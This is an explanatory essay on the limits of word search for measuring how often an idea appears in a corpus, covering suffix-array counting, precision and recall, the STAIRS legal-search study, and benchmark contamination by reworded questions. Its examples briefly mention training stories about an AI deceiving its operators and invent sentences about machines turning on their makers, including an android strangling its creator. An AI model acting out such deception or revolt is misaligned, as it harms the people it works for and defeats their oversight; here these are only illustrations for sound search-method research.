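# Why lexical search cannot measure how often an idea, attitude or narrative appears in a corpus

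## What a word search counts and what it leaves out

A corpus is a body of text collected for a purpose, such as a company's emails, a century of newspapers, or the web pages used to train a language model. The usual way to search one is lexical search, which matches words, phrases or character patterns without interpreting their meaning. It is fast, inexpensive and easy to repeat, and it produces a count.

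Researchers often want to know how many texts express an idea, rather than how many contain a particular word. A historian may want to know how common an attitude was in 1920, and an AI developer may want to know how many training documents tell a story about an AI that deceives its operators. Words are evidence of such things, but a text can use the searched words without expressing the idea, or express the idea in other words. The problem is what researchers can learn from the number of matching texts about the number that express the idea.

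### How the counting works

Until recently the obstacle was size. A pretraining corpus, the text on which developers first train a language model, can run to trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a program that read all of it for every query would be useless in practice. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, got round this with a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text by what follows it. Take the six words "to be or not to be". Each word starts a suffix, meaning the stretch from there to the end, and in alphabetical order the suffixes are:

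1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

The index stores only the starting positions, in this order. Every occurrence of "to be" begins a suffix, and sorting has put those suffixes side by side, here in the last two lines. To count a phrase, the program finds where its block of lines starts and ends. It compares the phrase with the middle line, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats, so doubling the length of the corpus adds only one step. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), by one of infini-gram's developers, puts the whole search at about 80 disk reads. Liu and colleagues report that a count on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes under 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase has two tokens or a thousand.

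A word search can count a single phrase exactly, so errors in measuring an idea don't come from miscounting. According to *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the public search service Infini-gram, "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, an open reproduction of the training data for the LLaMA models.

Infini-gram counts exact matches of n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. Its tokenizer distinguishes capital letters and leading spaces, so "Machines" at the start of a sentence and "machines" in the middle of one need separate queries. A search for "a" counts only the token for a word-initial "a", not every occurrence of the letter. To count every form of a term, researchers have to list the forms and join them with OR. Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025) found in *Counting Clues* that most medical terms needed four variants, the most that infini-gram accepted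 in one OR clause. For terms with more, they had to split the query and combine the partial counts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) later built a more compact index in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, using the bytes of the text instead of tokens. This removes the problem with token boundaries, but capital and lowercase letters still don't match because they are different bytes.

Queries that join phrases with AND are even less exact. Infini-gram counts places where the phrases occur near each other, within 100 tokens by default and at most 1,000 on the public service, though users who run their own copy can set a wider distance. In an example from Infini-gram's *Python Package* documentation, "natural language processing" and "deep learning" occur together 6 times in a small corpus at the default distance and 14 times at 1,000 tokens. When a phrase is very common, the program examines only a random sample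 of its occurrences and extrapolates. In another example from the same documentation, the default estimate for "this" near "that" is 982,128, while the exact count is 480,107. According to the public service's documentation, even a simple query such as "birds AND oil" can return zero.

A thousand tokens is enough to span an average web document, which Liu and colleagues put at 857 tokens, but far too few for a novel. The search counts every occurrence of a phrase, so an article that repeats it ten times adds ten to the count, and the total doesn't show how many articles contain the phrase.

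### Where exact matching is enough

Lexical search works well for finding names, quotations and copied text, because the searcher is looking for specific wording. Infini-gram's developer used the same sorted index to remove repeated passages from a dataset of ten trillion tokens, which reduced it to 8.5 trillion. He also helped build a tool that finds training documents containing word-for-word stretches of a language model's answer. Others use n-gram overlap to look for exam questions that have leaked into training data. Even when tracing copies, though, a matching phrase sometimes refers to something else. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* gives the example of a model writing that Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy", where the matching training page may well be about somebody else.

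Jia and colleagues pushed exact counts a good deal further, into medical diagnosis. They took 719 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, each of which describes a patient and offers five diagnoses. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out five short clinical clues from each description. After that no language model took part. The researchers used infini-gram to count how often each diagnosis d occurs in a corpus, C(d), and how often it occurs within 1,000 tokens of each clue, C(d, clue), and they scored the diagnoses by

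score(d) = C(d) × [C(d, clue 1) / C(d)] × … × [C(d, clue 5) / C(d)]

with a small constant added so that a single zero would not reduce the product to nothing. This is the method known as naive Bayes: it starts from how common the diagnosis is in the corpus and multiplies by how often each clue accompanies it, as if the clues were independent of one another.

Guessing would get 20% of the questions right. Counts from the Dolma corpus got 46.7% right, compared with 44.1% for OLMo Instruct 7B, a small language model pretrained on Dolma. Counts from RedPajama got 44.5%, compared with 47.0% for LLaMA 65B. These are striking results for a procedure that only counts strings, although neither model is near the frontier, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

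In one of their questions, for example, the patient has double vision and a drooping eyelid, and the right answer is myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. "Double vision" occurs near "multiple sclerosis" about twice as often as near "myasthenia gravis" (10,611 times against 5,363). But "multiple sclerosis" appears 1,590,018 times in the corpus, and "myasthenia gravis" only 172,022 times. Per mention, "double vision" therefore occurs near "myasthenia gravis" more than four times as often, which favors the right answer.

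In the same example, "muscle weakness" occurs near "myasthenia gravis" almost 50,000 times, but "diminished motor strength", which a doctor would take to mean much the same, never does. That phrase never occurred near the other four diagnoses either, and the correct answer still ranked first. In another question, a zero count did lower the correct answer's rank. "Throbbing headache" never occurred near the correct answer, hypertensive emergency, which ranked fourth. When Jia and colleagues added "pulsatile headache", "pounding headache" and "vascular headache" to the search, it rose to first.

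Adding synonyms does not reliably solve this problem, though. In a third question, the researchers added "high blood pressure" and two similar phrases to "hypertension", but the correct answer still had no matches and the competing answers gained matches. They found no standard synonym to add for the description of a patient who smells burnt rubber.

### The same idea in other words

Clinical clues are an easy case for a word search, since doctors write about symptoms in a fairly fixed vocabulary and mostly mean what they write. The idea that "machines will turn on their makers" is looser. The invented sentences below all express it without using any of those six words.

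| Form | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | The same statement in different words | One day the robots are going to rise up against the people who built them. |
| Implicature | What a writer conveys without stating it | Find out where the plug is before you let that thing get any cleverer. |
| Irony | Words whose literal meaning is at odds with what the writer means | I'm sure our silicon butlers are going to stay grateful for ever. |
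| Fiction | An account of invented events that the writer does not put forward as true | The android thanked the old professor for the gift of hands, then closed them round his throat. |
| Framing | Selection and emphasis that present an issue as a certain kind of problem | The minister has promised the data centre more guards, this time facing inwards. |

The forms overlap (the sentence about the guards also works by implicature), but they cause different problems for a word search. A longer list of words catches some paraphrases. Adding "robots" and "rise up", for example, would match the first sentence. No such list works for the second, because "plug" mostly occurs in texts about kettles and lamps. The ironic sentence is harder still, since a query that matched it would probably be a query for texts about loyal robots. For the android example, the researcher has to decide before counting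 whether to include a murder in a novel at all, because it depicts the idea without asserting it.

A word search can also count sentences that don't express the idea. A search for "machines will turn on their makers" would match "Nobody serious believes that machines will turn on their makers", which denies the idea, and "The new washing machines will turn on their makers' logo when the door shuts", which has nothing to do with it.

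Newer search tools accept looser matches. *SoftMatcha* (2025) represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers, with similar vectors for words used in similar contexts. It accepts words whose vectors are close to those of the query words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 1.4 trillion tokens and allowed for extra or missing words, with nearly all searches finishing in under 0.3 seconds. A tool like this should find "robots will turn on their creators", but it is unlikely to find the plug or butler examples, because their words don't correspond one by one to those in the query.

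Soft matching finds more phrases than exact search, but it can be less accurate. *SoftMatcha* returns "Lemma 5" as a match for "Theorem 1", and Yoneda and colleagues give "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity score of about 0.62, where identical phrases score 1. That score is a fair measure of similarity, but it doesn't help someone count gold medals. The number of hits also depends on the similarity threshold the user sets. SoftMatcha 2 can lower the threshold automatically until it finds as many matching patterns as the user requested. That is sensible for finding examples, but the resulting count partly depends on how many patterns the user requested.

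### From hits to texts

The error in a count depends on two proportions, precision and recall. Suppose a query returns H hits, where for simplicity a hit is a matching document, counted once however often it repeats the phrase. The researcher wants to know T, the number of documents that contain the idea. Trained readers decide which documents those are, and their judgements are called reference labels. Precision, P, is the share of the H hits that contain the idea. Recall, R, is the share of the T documents that the query finds.

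The documents that both match and contain the idea make up P of the hits, so there are H × P of them. They also make up R of the documents sought, so there are T × R of them. These are the same documents, and therefore T × R = H × P, or

**T = H × P / R**

that is, texts containing the idea = hits × precision / recall.

A query might match 20,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000. Readers check a sample of the matches and find that 30% contain the idea, so precision is 0.30 and 6,000 of the matches are relevant. If recall is 0.20, those 6,000 are a fifth of the documents that contain the idea, and the corpus holds 30,000 of them. If recall is 0.60, it holds 10,000. The idea's prevalence, meaning the share of documents that contain it, is 3% in the first case and 1% in the second. The search gives 2% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

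The raw count would be right only if recall were also 0.30, because the number of false hits would then equal the number of missed documents. A raw count can thus be accurate even when most of its hits are wrong. If all 20,000 hits were correct but recall were 0.20, the raw count would be far too low, since the true figure would be 100,000.

Precision is easier to measure than recall because it requires reading only the hits. Measuring recall also requires checking the documents that the query did not return, 980,000 of them in this example. If recall is 0.20, then 24,000 of these contain the idea, and a random sample of 1,000 will include about 24 of them. If recall is 0.60, the sample will include about four. Telling the two cases apart is feasible, but it takes a lot of reading to find a few examples, and the amount of reading grows quickly as the idea gets rarer. Small errors also matter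 when recall is low. If the estimate is 0.20, give or take 0.05, the total number of documents containing the idea could be anywhere from 24,000 to 40,000.

### Trends

As is often argued, yearly counts that are too low can still show a trend, but only if the query misses the same share of relevant texts every year. If it always misses four in five, for example, a rise in the counts still reflects a rise in the number of relevant texts.

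Suppose writers express an idea in many different ways in the first year. Then a film or a bestseller popularizes the wording used in the query, and in the second year twice as many of the texts that contain the idea use that wording. The search now finds twice as many of these texts, although the number of texts containing the idea and the size of the corpus have not changed.

| | First year | Second year |
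| --- | --- | --- |
| Hits | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Hits that contain the idea | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Texts that contain the idea | 30,000 | 30,000 |

A chart of the hits would wrongly show the idea doubling in a year. Checking precision would not expose the mistake, since readers who sampled the hits would find that 30% expressed the idea in both years. A chart can also miss a real increase. If writers drop the old wording, recall may fall from 0.20 to 0.10 while hits stay at 20,000. The chart would then be flat even though the number of texts expressing the idea had doubled from 30,000 to 60,000.

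Dividing the formula for the second year by the formula for the first gives the condition for a valid trend:

T₂ / T₁ = (H₂ / H₁) × (P₂ / R₂) / (P₁ / R₁)

The ratio of hits between two years equals the ratio of texts that express the idea only when precision divided by recall is the same in both years. Precision and recall can both change if they change in proportion. For example, if precision rises from 0.30 to 0.45 and recall from 0.20 to 0.30, the quotient stays at 1.5 and the ratio of hits is still accurate. If the corpus grows, the researcher has to divide each year's count by the size of the corpus that year, but the same condition applies. A count of occurrences, such as infini-gram returns, requires the further assumption that matching documents repeat the phrase about as often in one year as in the other.

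The same reasoning applies to comparisons between two newspapers, two countries or two diagnoses. The search for "throbbing headache" apparently went wrong this way, because it missed more of the relevant text for hypertensive emergency than for the other diagnoses. Jia and colleagues could see the error because the exam came with an answer key. A chart of yearly hits has no answer key, so whoever draws it has to collect reference labels for documents from both ends of the period, including documents the query missed as well as those it found.

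## Lawyers searching their own files: the STAIRS experiment

A company's files don't come with a list of which documents are relevant to a given question, so measuring what a word search misses requires making that list by hand. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) did this for a file that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers searched it with STAIRS, an IBM program that found words anywhere in a document's text. Users could combine words with AND and OR, or require them to appear in the same paragraph, in the same sentence or side by side.

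The file held just under 40,000 documents, or roughly 350,000 pages. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the case as a $237 million suit over the building of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system. The two lawyers and two paralegals in the experiment had spent a year selecting these documents from a larger set, so they had seen all of them before.

The principal defense attorneys wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals turned each request into queries and sent copies of the documents they found to the lawyer who had made it. The lawyer graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for any number of further searches. According to Blair, no search ended after a single query, and many queries went through ten or more revisions. The lawyers had said that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend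 the case. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that he or she believed it had found at least that share.

### Finding the missed documents

The lawyers' grades gave the precision of each search directly. To estimate recall, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. Blair later wrote that most requests had only 100 to 200 relevant documents, at most half a percent of the file. When he and Maron sampled the whole file at random as a check, they found no relevant documents that the searches had missed.

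The evaluators therefore sampled where missed documents were most likely to be. For the invented query "accident AND train AND brakes AND June", a document that contains "train", "brakes" and "June" but not "accident" may well describe the same event using a different word. The evaluators formed sets of such documents by excluding one word of a query at a time, then two, then three. A four-word query gives 14 sets (four, six and four), which don't overlap with each other or with the documents already retrieved. The evaluators also widened the sets with synonyms.

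They then drew random samples from these sets and sent them to the lawyers, who did not know that they were grading samples rather than results from their own searches. Blair and Maron used the share of relevant documents in the samples to estimate how many relevant documents the sets contained. They added the relevant documents already retrieved to get an estimated total, which they used to calculate recall. Unretrieved relevant documents outside the sets were not counted, so every recall figure is a maximum. The grades were fairly reliable. When the lawyers unknowingly graded some documents twice, none moved between relevant and irrelevant.

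Blair and Maron calculated precision and recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% recall that the lawyers believed they had.

Individual requests varied widely around the averages, which matters more to someone counting ideas than it did to the lawyers. The last column of this table applies the formula from the previous section, hits × precision / recall, to four of the requests.

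| Request | Precision | Recall | Relevant documents in the file per 100 retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 99.0% | 78.7% | 126 |
| 21 | 33.8% | 41.0% | 82 |
| 23 | 100.0% | 2.8% | about 3,600 |
| 28 | 19.6% | 50.0% | 39 |

The individual figures are rough because they rest on samples. But even when the same people searched the same file with the same program, a hundred hits could mean 39 relevant documents or several thousand. The number of hits would therefore have been very weak evidence of which issues the file discussed most.

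### One accident under many names

One request concerned an accident that had become part of the lawsuit. The paralegals searched for "accident" or "accidents" together with several proper names. Blair and Maron later found relevant documents that called it an "event", an "incident", a "situation", a "problem" or a "difficulty", often without any of the names. One letter referred to "the subject of your last letter". The minutes of a meeting about the accident opened with "We all know why we're here". Some documents discussed only the technical causes, and others dated from before the accident and so could not mention it.

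The choice of word often depended on the writer's point of view. People who criticized what had happened called it an accident, while those who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". The query therefore missed some attitudes more than others, and a researcher who used it to study how the company's staff felt about the accident would have found a disproportionate share of critics.

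Searching for technical terms was no more reliable. The paralegals had searched for "trap correction", but the evaluators found the same thing called the "wire warp" in some documents and the "shunt correction system" in others. Its inventor, a man named Coxwell, called it the "Roman circle method" in his own papers. In documents about tests in another city, it was the "air truck". Blair and Maron ran out of time after more than 40 hours of searching, and they saw no reason to think the list of names was complete.

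For another request, the searchers had used three key terms and the evaluators found 26 more. For a third, the searchers had used four and the evaluators found 44 more. Some searches missed documents because of trivial misspellings, such as "guage" for "gauge". Others missed documents that were more detailed than the query. A search for "steel quantity", for example, missed documents that gave the number of girders and beams.

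### Why recall was low and nobody noticed

Many single words retrieved more than 10,000 documents, far too many to read, so the searchers narrowed their queries by joining words with AND. Blair and Maron show with a simple calculation how much this can cost. Suppose the searcher thinks of one useful word with probability 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7. For a second word the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. If all four are independent, the chance that a query joining the two words finds a given relevant document is

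0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

With five words and a probability of 0.7 at every step, the combined probability drops to 0.028. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes independence when documents about the same event tend to share vocabulary, and because the lawyers combined the results of many queries. The direction is still right, since each added AND can only remove documents from the results.

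The lawyers saw only the documents the searches retrieved, about four-fifths of which were useful. They could not tell from these how many useful documents the searches had missed. Finding a lot on a subject makes it seem that little remains hidden. Blair calls this mistake the "fallacy of abundance", a term he takes from the information scientist Don Swanson.

The lawyers had selected the documents themselves, yet they could not tell that the searches had missed some. Blair's explanation is that they remembered the gist of what they had read but not the wording, which the program needed. Sometimes a lawyer did say that there ought to be more documents than the search had found. The searching then always continued until the lawyer was satisfied.

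To check whether the paralegals were at fault, Blair and Maron had the lawyers work at the terminal themselves on five requests. The lawyers' average recall was 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegals on the same requests, a difference too small to be statistically significant with five cases. The searchers did not improve during the experiment. IBM thought them good enough to demonstrate STAIRS to potential customers. It also claimed that its internal studies had found recall of 80 to 90%.

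### Choosing words for a topic

In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words that people spontaneously choose for things in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favored the same term was below 0.20. A system that recognizes only one word for each thing will therefore fail most people on their first attempt, even if the word is a sensible choice. In a passage that Durusau quotes on his blog, Furnas and colleagues report that long lists of alternative names raised success rates by a factor of three to five.

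King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (2017), tested people on a task closer to a researcher's. They asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, to list keywords that would pick out the posts about Obamacare, and exclude the rest, from a set of 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare". The posts dated from around the time of the Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare, and the participants could look at a sample of them.

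The median list had eight words. Together the 43 people produced 149 different words, and 66% of these appeared on only one person's list. In a second test, about the bombing of the 2013 Boston Marathon, the figure was 59%. No two people wrote the same list, yet nearly all the words were recognizably related to the topic. As with the lawyers, people could recognize a good search term far more easily than they could think of one.

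King and colleagues then checked whether the differences between the lists affected a result. They retrieved posts with each of the 43 Boston lists and measured the posts' average sentiment by scoring every word as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). The public mood they found depended on who had written the list. Some lists produced a very negative average, others a slightly negative one, and a few a positive one. After the attack, many people in Boston had begun to post under #BostonStrong, so a list that included such expressions of solidarity retrieved more cheerful posts than one built around the bombing itself.

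### Salton's objection

Gerard Salton, a leading developer of automatic text search, thought that Blair and Maron had drawn the wrong conclusion. They had ended their paper with a harsh verdict on full-text search in general, and suggested that human indexers, who assign subject terms to each document, would do better. Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, pointed out that they had neither tested human indexing nor compared a large file with a small one. He considered the STAIRS result typical of working systems, and even rather good.

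His main comparison was with Medlars, a medical search service that relied on expert indexers and covered over 700,000 documents. When its users asked narrow questions, recall was 19% and precision 80%, almost exactly the STAIRS result. When they asked broad ones, recall rose to 89% and precision fell to 20%. Those broad searches returned only 500 to 600 documents each, so a high-recall search of a large collection did not have to return more documents than a user could manage.

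Salton also cited a test on 44,000 aerospace documents, about as many as in the lawyers' file. A word search of titles and abstracts reached 78% recall and 63% precision, compared with 56% and 74% for human indexing. This is the strongest evidence against treating 20% recall as a general figure for word search. Salton thought that the type of query and the uniformity of the subject probably mattered more than the size of the collection. That seems plausible, since engineers summarizing their results for other engineers have little reason to use euphemisms like "unfortunate situation".

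Blair and Maron replied point by point in 1990. In his 1996 essay, Blair warned more generally that a high recall figure can mean either that a search found nearly everything or that the evaluator hardly looked for what it missed. His example was Carol Tenopir's 1985 study of *Harvard Business Review* articles, which readers often cited in favor of full-text search. Tenopir compared four search methods and calculated recall using only the relevant documents that at least one of them had found, so documents that all four missed did not lower any method's recall.

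Blair also conceded that he and Maron had never compared STAIRS with human indexing, and that full-text search was better than nothing once documents came in electronic form. The lawyers' file, by contrast, had to be typed into STAIRS, which cost about a million dollars. Blair expected higher recall in newspaper archives for searches on a named person or company, but not for a request such as recent articles about religious cults. An article about Henry Kissinger, he reasoned, will contain his name.

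The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests about what matters for counting ideas. Salton thought that other methods missed about as many relevant documents as the lawyers' searches did, and he never claimed that the lawyers had found most of them.

The dispute lacked a common test, since the studies differed in their documents, their questions and their effort to find what the searches had missed. Blair complained in 1996 that the field still had no standard test. Legal search later got its own evaluation project, the TREC Legal Track, under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Baron (2025), who helped found it, coordinated its first four years, from 2006 to 2009.

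### Writing a better query

Unlike the lawyers, researchers who only want a count don't have to read every hit. They can join many words with OR, accept low precision, and correct for it by checking a sample of the hits. The broad Medlars searches suggest how much recall this can gain, but it doesn't help with names that nobody thought to include.

The lawyers' system had a thesaurus that was supposed to supply those names. An engineer had spent 18 months compiling it, at a cost of about $150,000. According to Blair, it led to no relevant documents that ordinary searching had not already found. It linked engineering terms to one another, while the lawyers needed the various ways people at the company had talked about the issues in the lawsuit.

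King and colleagues take the words from the documents instead. They start with a set of texts known to be about the topic and train classifiers to tell these from a larger, mixed collection. The useful texts are those in the mixed collection that the classifiers wrongly assign to the first set. The program lists the words that best distinguish these texts from the rest of the mixed collection, and a person picks out the relevant words and repeats the process. In a test on posts about the Boston bombing, the program's first list already included "prayforboston". Blair and Maron had got from "trap correction" to "air truck" in much the same way, but by hand.

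A language model asked to expand a query should easily supply "incident", "unfortunate situation" and "guage". It could not guess "air truck" from general knowledge, because only one group of people used the phrase that way. To find it, the model would have to read some of the documents, pick up new names and search again, which it could do much faster than two researchers with a terminal. Even then, it would be hard to write a query that retrieved the minutes beginning "We all know why we're here" without having read them first. A model could also read every document and judge it directly, but that would be classification rather than word search.

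## Reworded test questions in training data

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If a benchmark's questions also appear in a model's training data, the model may have learned the answers, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. Developers call this contamination and search their corpora for it. A word search should be easy here because the developer has the exact text of every question, whereas the lawyers in the STAIRS experiment had to guess how people had described an accident.

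### The n-gram test

The usual test looks for n-grams that a benchmark and a training document have in common. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes an early version, used for GPT-3. The developers looked for shared 13-grams and deleted each one along with a 200-character window around it. They ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents, because most of these were legal boilerplate or common phrases that they wanted the model to learn.

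*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team on six open language models, describes a recent version in more detail. The team's program works as follows:

1. It splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage to read.
2. It stores every sequence of eight consecutive tokens from the question in an index.
3. It goes through each training document and looks for a sequence of eight tokens that is in the index.
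4. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token to see how far the two texts agree.
5. It scores the overlap. Rare sequences count for more than common ones, and short items have to match more closely than long ones.

The K2 Team deleted every document that scored 0.85 or more against any of the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. In the datasets it had finished cleaning, that came to 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches. About 172,000 of the matches scored 0.95 or higher, which makes them nearly exact copies. The test can hardly find anything except nearly exact copies, so looser copies aren't necessarily rare. The team acknowledges that the test will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

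An invented example shows why.

| Version | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A library charges 20 cents a day for each overdue book. Maya returns three books that are each five days late. How much does she owe? | $3.00 |
| Reworded | Three of Maya's library books came back five days after they were due. The fine is 20 cents per book per day. What must she pay? | $3.00 |
| New numbers | A library charges 30 cents a day for each overdue book. Maya returns three books that are each six days late. How much does she owe? | $5.40 |

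The original has 26 words, which form 19 eight-word sequences (words 1 to 8, words 2 to 9, and so on), and none of these occurs in the reworded version. The longest runs the two versions share, "20 cents" and "five days", are only two words long. But the same multiplication, 3 × 5 × 20 cents, solves both, so a model that had trained on the reworded question and its answer would have little left to work out. A test for shared two-word sequences would flag the reworded question, but it would also flag every other text that mentions "five days".

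The version with new numbers shares a 14-word run with the original, so even a 13-gram test would flag it, although the two questions have different answers.

Soft matching helps somewhat. Yoneda and colleagues list 36 benchmark items that their soft search flagged and exact search did not. Soft search would probably still miss the reworded library question, which changes the order of the information as well as the words.

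### Training on reworded questions

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues tested how much training on reworded test questions could raise a model's score. They had a language model such as GPT-4 reword each question, and tried again if a contamination detector still found a match. They then trained small open models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM-8K (math word problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

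| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded test | After training on exact test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% | 100% |
| GSM-8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% | 100% |

GPT-4, which was then far ahead of models this small, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. The experiment was extreme because the models trained on a rewritten copy of the entire test, 16 times for MMLU. It shows that reworded questions can affect a score, but doesn't measure their effect in ordinary training.

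When Yang and colleagues mixed reworded pairs with unrelated ones, a 10-gram test caught none of the reworded pairs. This is partly a result of their method, which is designed to discard rewordings that a detector catches. The test also matched some unrelated questions. For example, it matched two different group theory problems because both offered the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on, in the same order.

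Their results from public training data are more telling, because nobody there had set out to evade a detector. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar training texts and asked GPT-4 whether any was a rewording. In a small sample of The Stack, a collection of computer code, they found rewordings of 31 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, or 18.9%. In a sample of RedPajama they found 14, or 8.5%. The MATH benchmark's training set also contained rewordings of its test questions. For example, the test question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" appears in the training set as "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

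CodeAlpaca, a set of training examples written by an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 21 HumanEval tasks. Reworded questions can therefore get into training data without anyone copying the test. This matters more now than in 2023, because developers train on much more machine-written text. The K2 Team generated about 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining.

### Soft contamination

In the preprint *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for such copies on a larger scale, in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. They call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test question if the two have equivalent content, whatever the wording, and they call contamination by semantic duplicates "soft". Olmo 3's developers had already run an n-gram filter, mainly on the text from the later part of pretraining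 (*Olmo 3*, 2025). N-gram filtering is normal practice. Of nine model reports that Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed, only the one for Gemini 2.5 mentions a check for meaning, without details. Some smaller developers do more. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes an 8-gram search followed by a search for paraphrases.

Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a whole text into a vector so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. They embedded the test questions, all the data for the final training stages and 1% of the pretraining text. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were duplicates. A harder task also counted as a duplicate if solving it would solve the test question.

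Every test item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. In CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, the share of items with a duplicate rose from 28% when the judge checked only the closest match to 77.5% when it checked the closest 100. Checking more matches, or searching the other 99% of the pretraining text, might well have raised the share further.

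The researchers also found word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic's 1,000 logic puzzles in the data for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. An n-gram test on that data should have caught them.

The figures for semantic duplicates depend heavily on what counts as one. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 of the pairs by how the training text was related to the test question:

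| Training text | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost word for word the same | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translated into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Asks for the logical complement | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general task that includes the test question | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

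Most of the CodeForces pairs are thus different problems that share a method of solution. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The judge matched it with the task of finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. A programmer can turn the first task into the second by counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, but many people would call that a shared technique rather than the same question. The 77.5% figure is therefore much too high as an estimate of rewordings and translations alone. The table doesn't show by how much, because it counts pairs and one test question can belong to many of them.

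The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with their own and found that it had missed many matches in which the training text was the more general task, but had wrongly accepted few pairs. They conclude that their estimates are too low. This is less certain for the share of questions with at least one duplicate, because one false match among a hundred candidates is enough to count a question.

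### Whether exact copies matter more

Yang and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that reworded copies of test questions affect a model much less than exact copies. If so, a string search would remove the copies that distort scores most, and missing the rest would be fairly harmless. Training on exact copies raised every model's score to 100%, while training on reworded copies did not. Training on HumanEval solutions translated into C raised CodeLlama 13B's score only from 36.0% to 48.2%.

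Spiesberger and colleagues made the comparison with fewer copies. They used murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark, which had no duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. Each mystery is built on a plan of clues and suspects, so they could write new stories from the same plan with minor changes. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with four reworded copies of each of 125 mysteries. In another run, they used four exact copies instead. After training the models for ten passes through the data, they tested them on those 125 mysteries and 125 others that had no copies.

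| Model | Test questions | No copies in training | Reworded copies | Exact copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | Copied | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Not copied | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Copied | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Not copied | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Copied | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Not copied | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

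Exact copies raised scores on the copied questions more than reworded copies did, bringing both Qwen models close to a perfect score. But a filter that removed every exact copy and left the reworded ones would still have left scores 10 to 17 points too high. The reworded copies also raised all three models' scores on mysteries they had never seen in any form, apparently because the models had learned how this kind of puzzle works, which doesn't depend on the wording of any one question. Exact copies also helped the two Qwen models with the unseen mysteries, but gave Olmo 3 almost no gain. That contrast is only suggestive, because Olmo 3's scores with reworded and with exact copies did not differ significantly.

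The experiment based its number of copies on MBPP, whose simple exercises have duplicates throughout the corpus, so that number is probably too high for a harder benchmark. The effect also varied. In a separate experiment, Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score hardly changed after training on paraphrased puzzles, but fell from 36.9% to about 28% after training on puzzles that the researchers had paraphrased, reordered and moved to a new subject.

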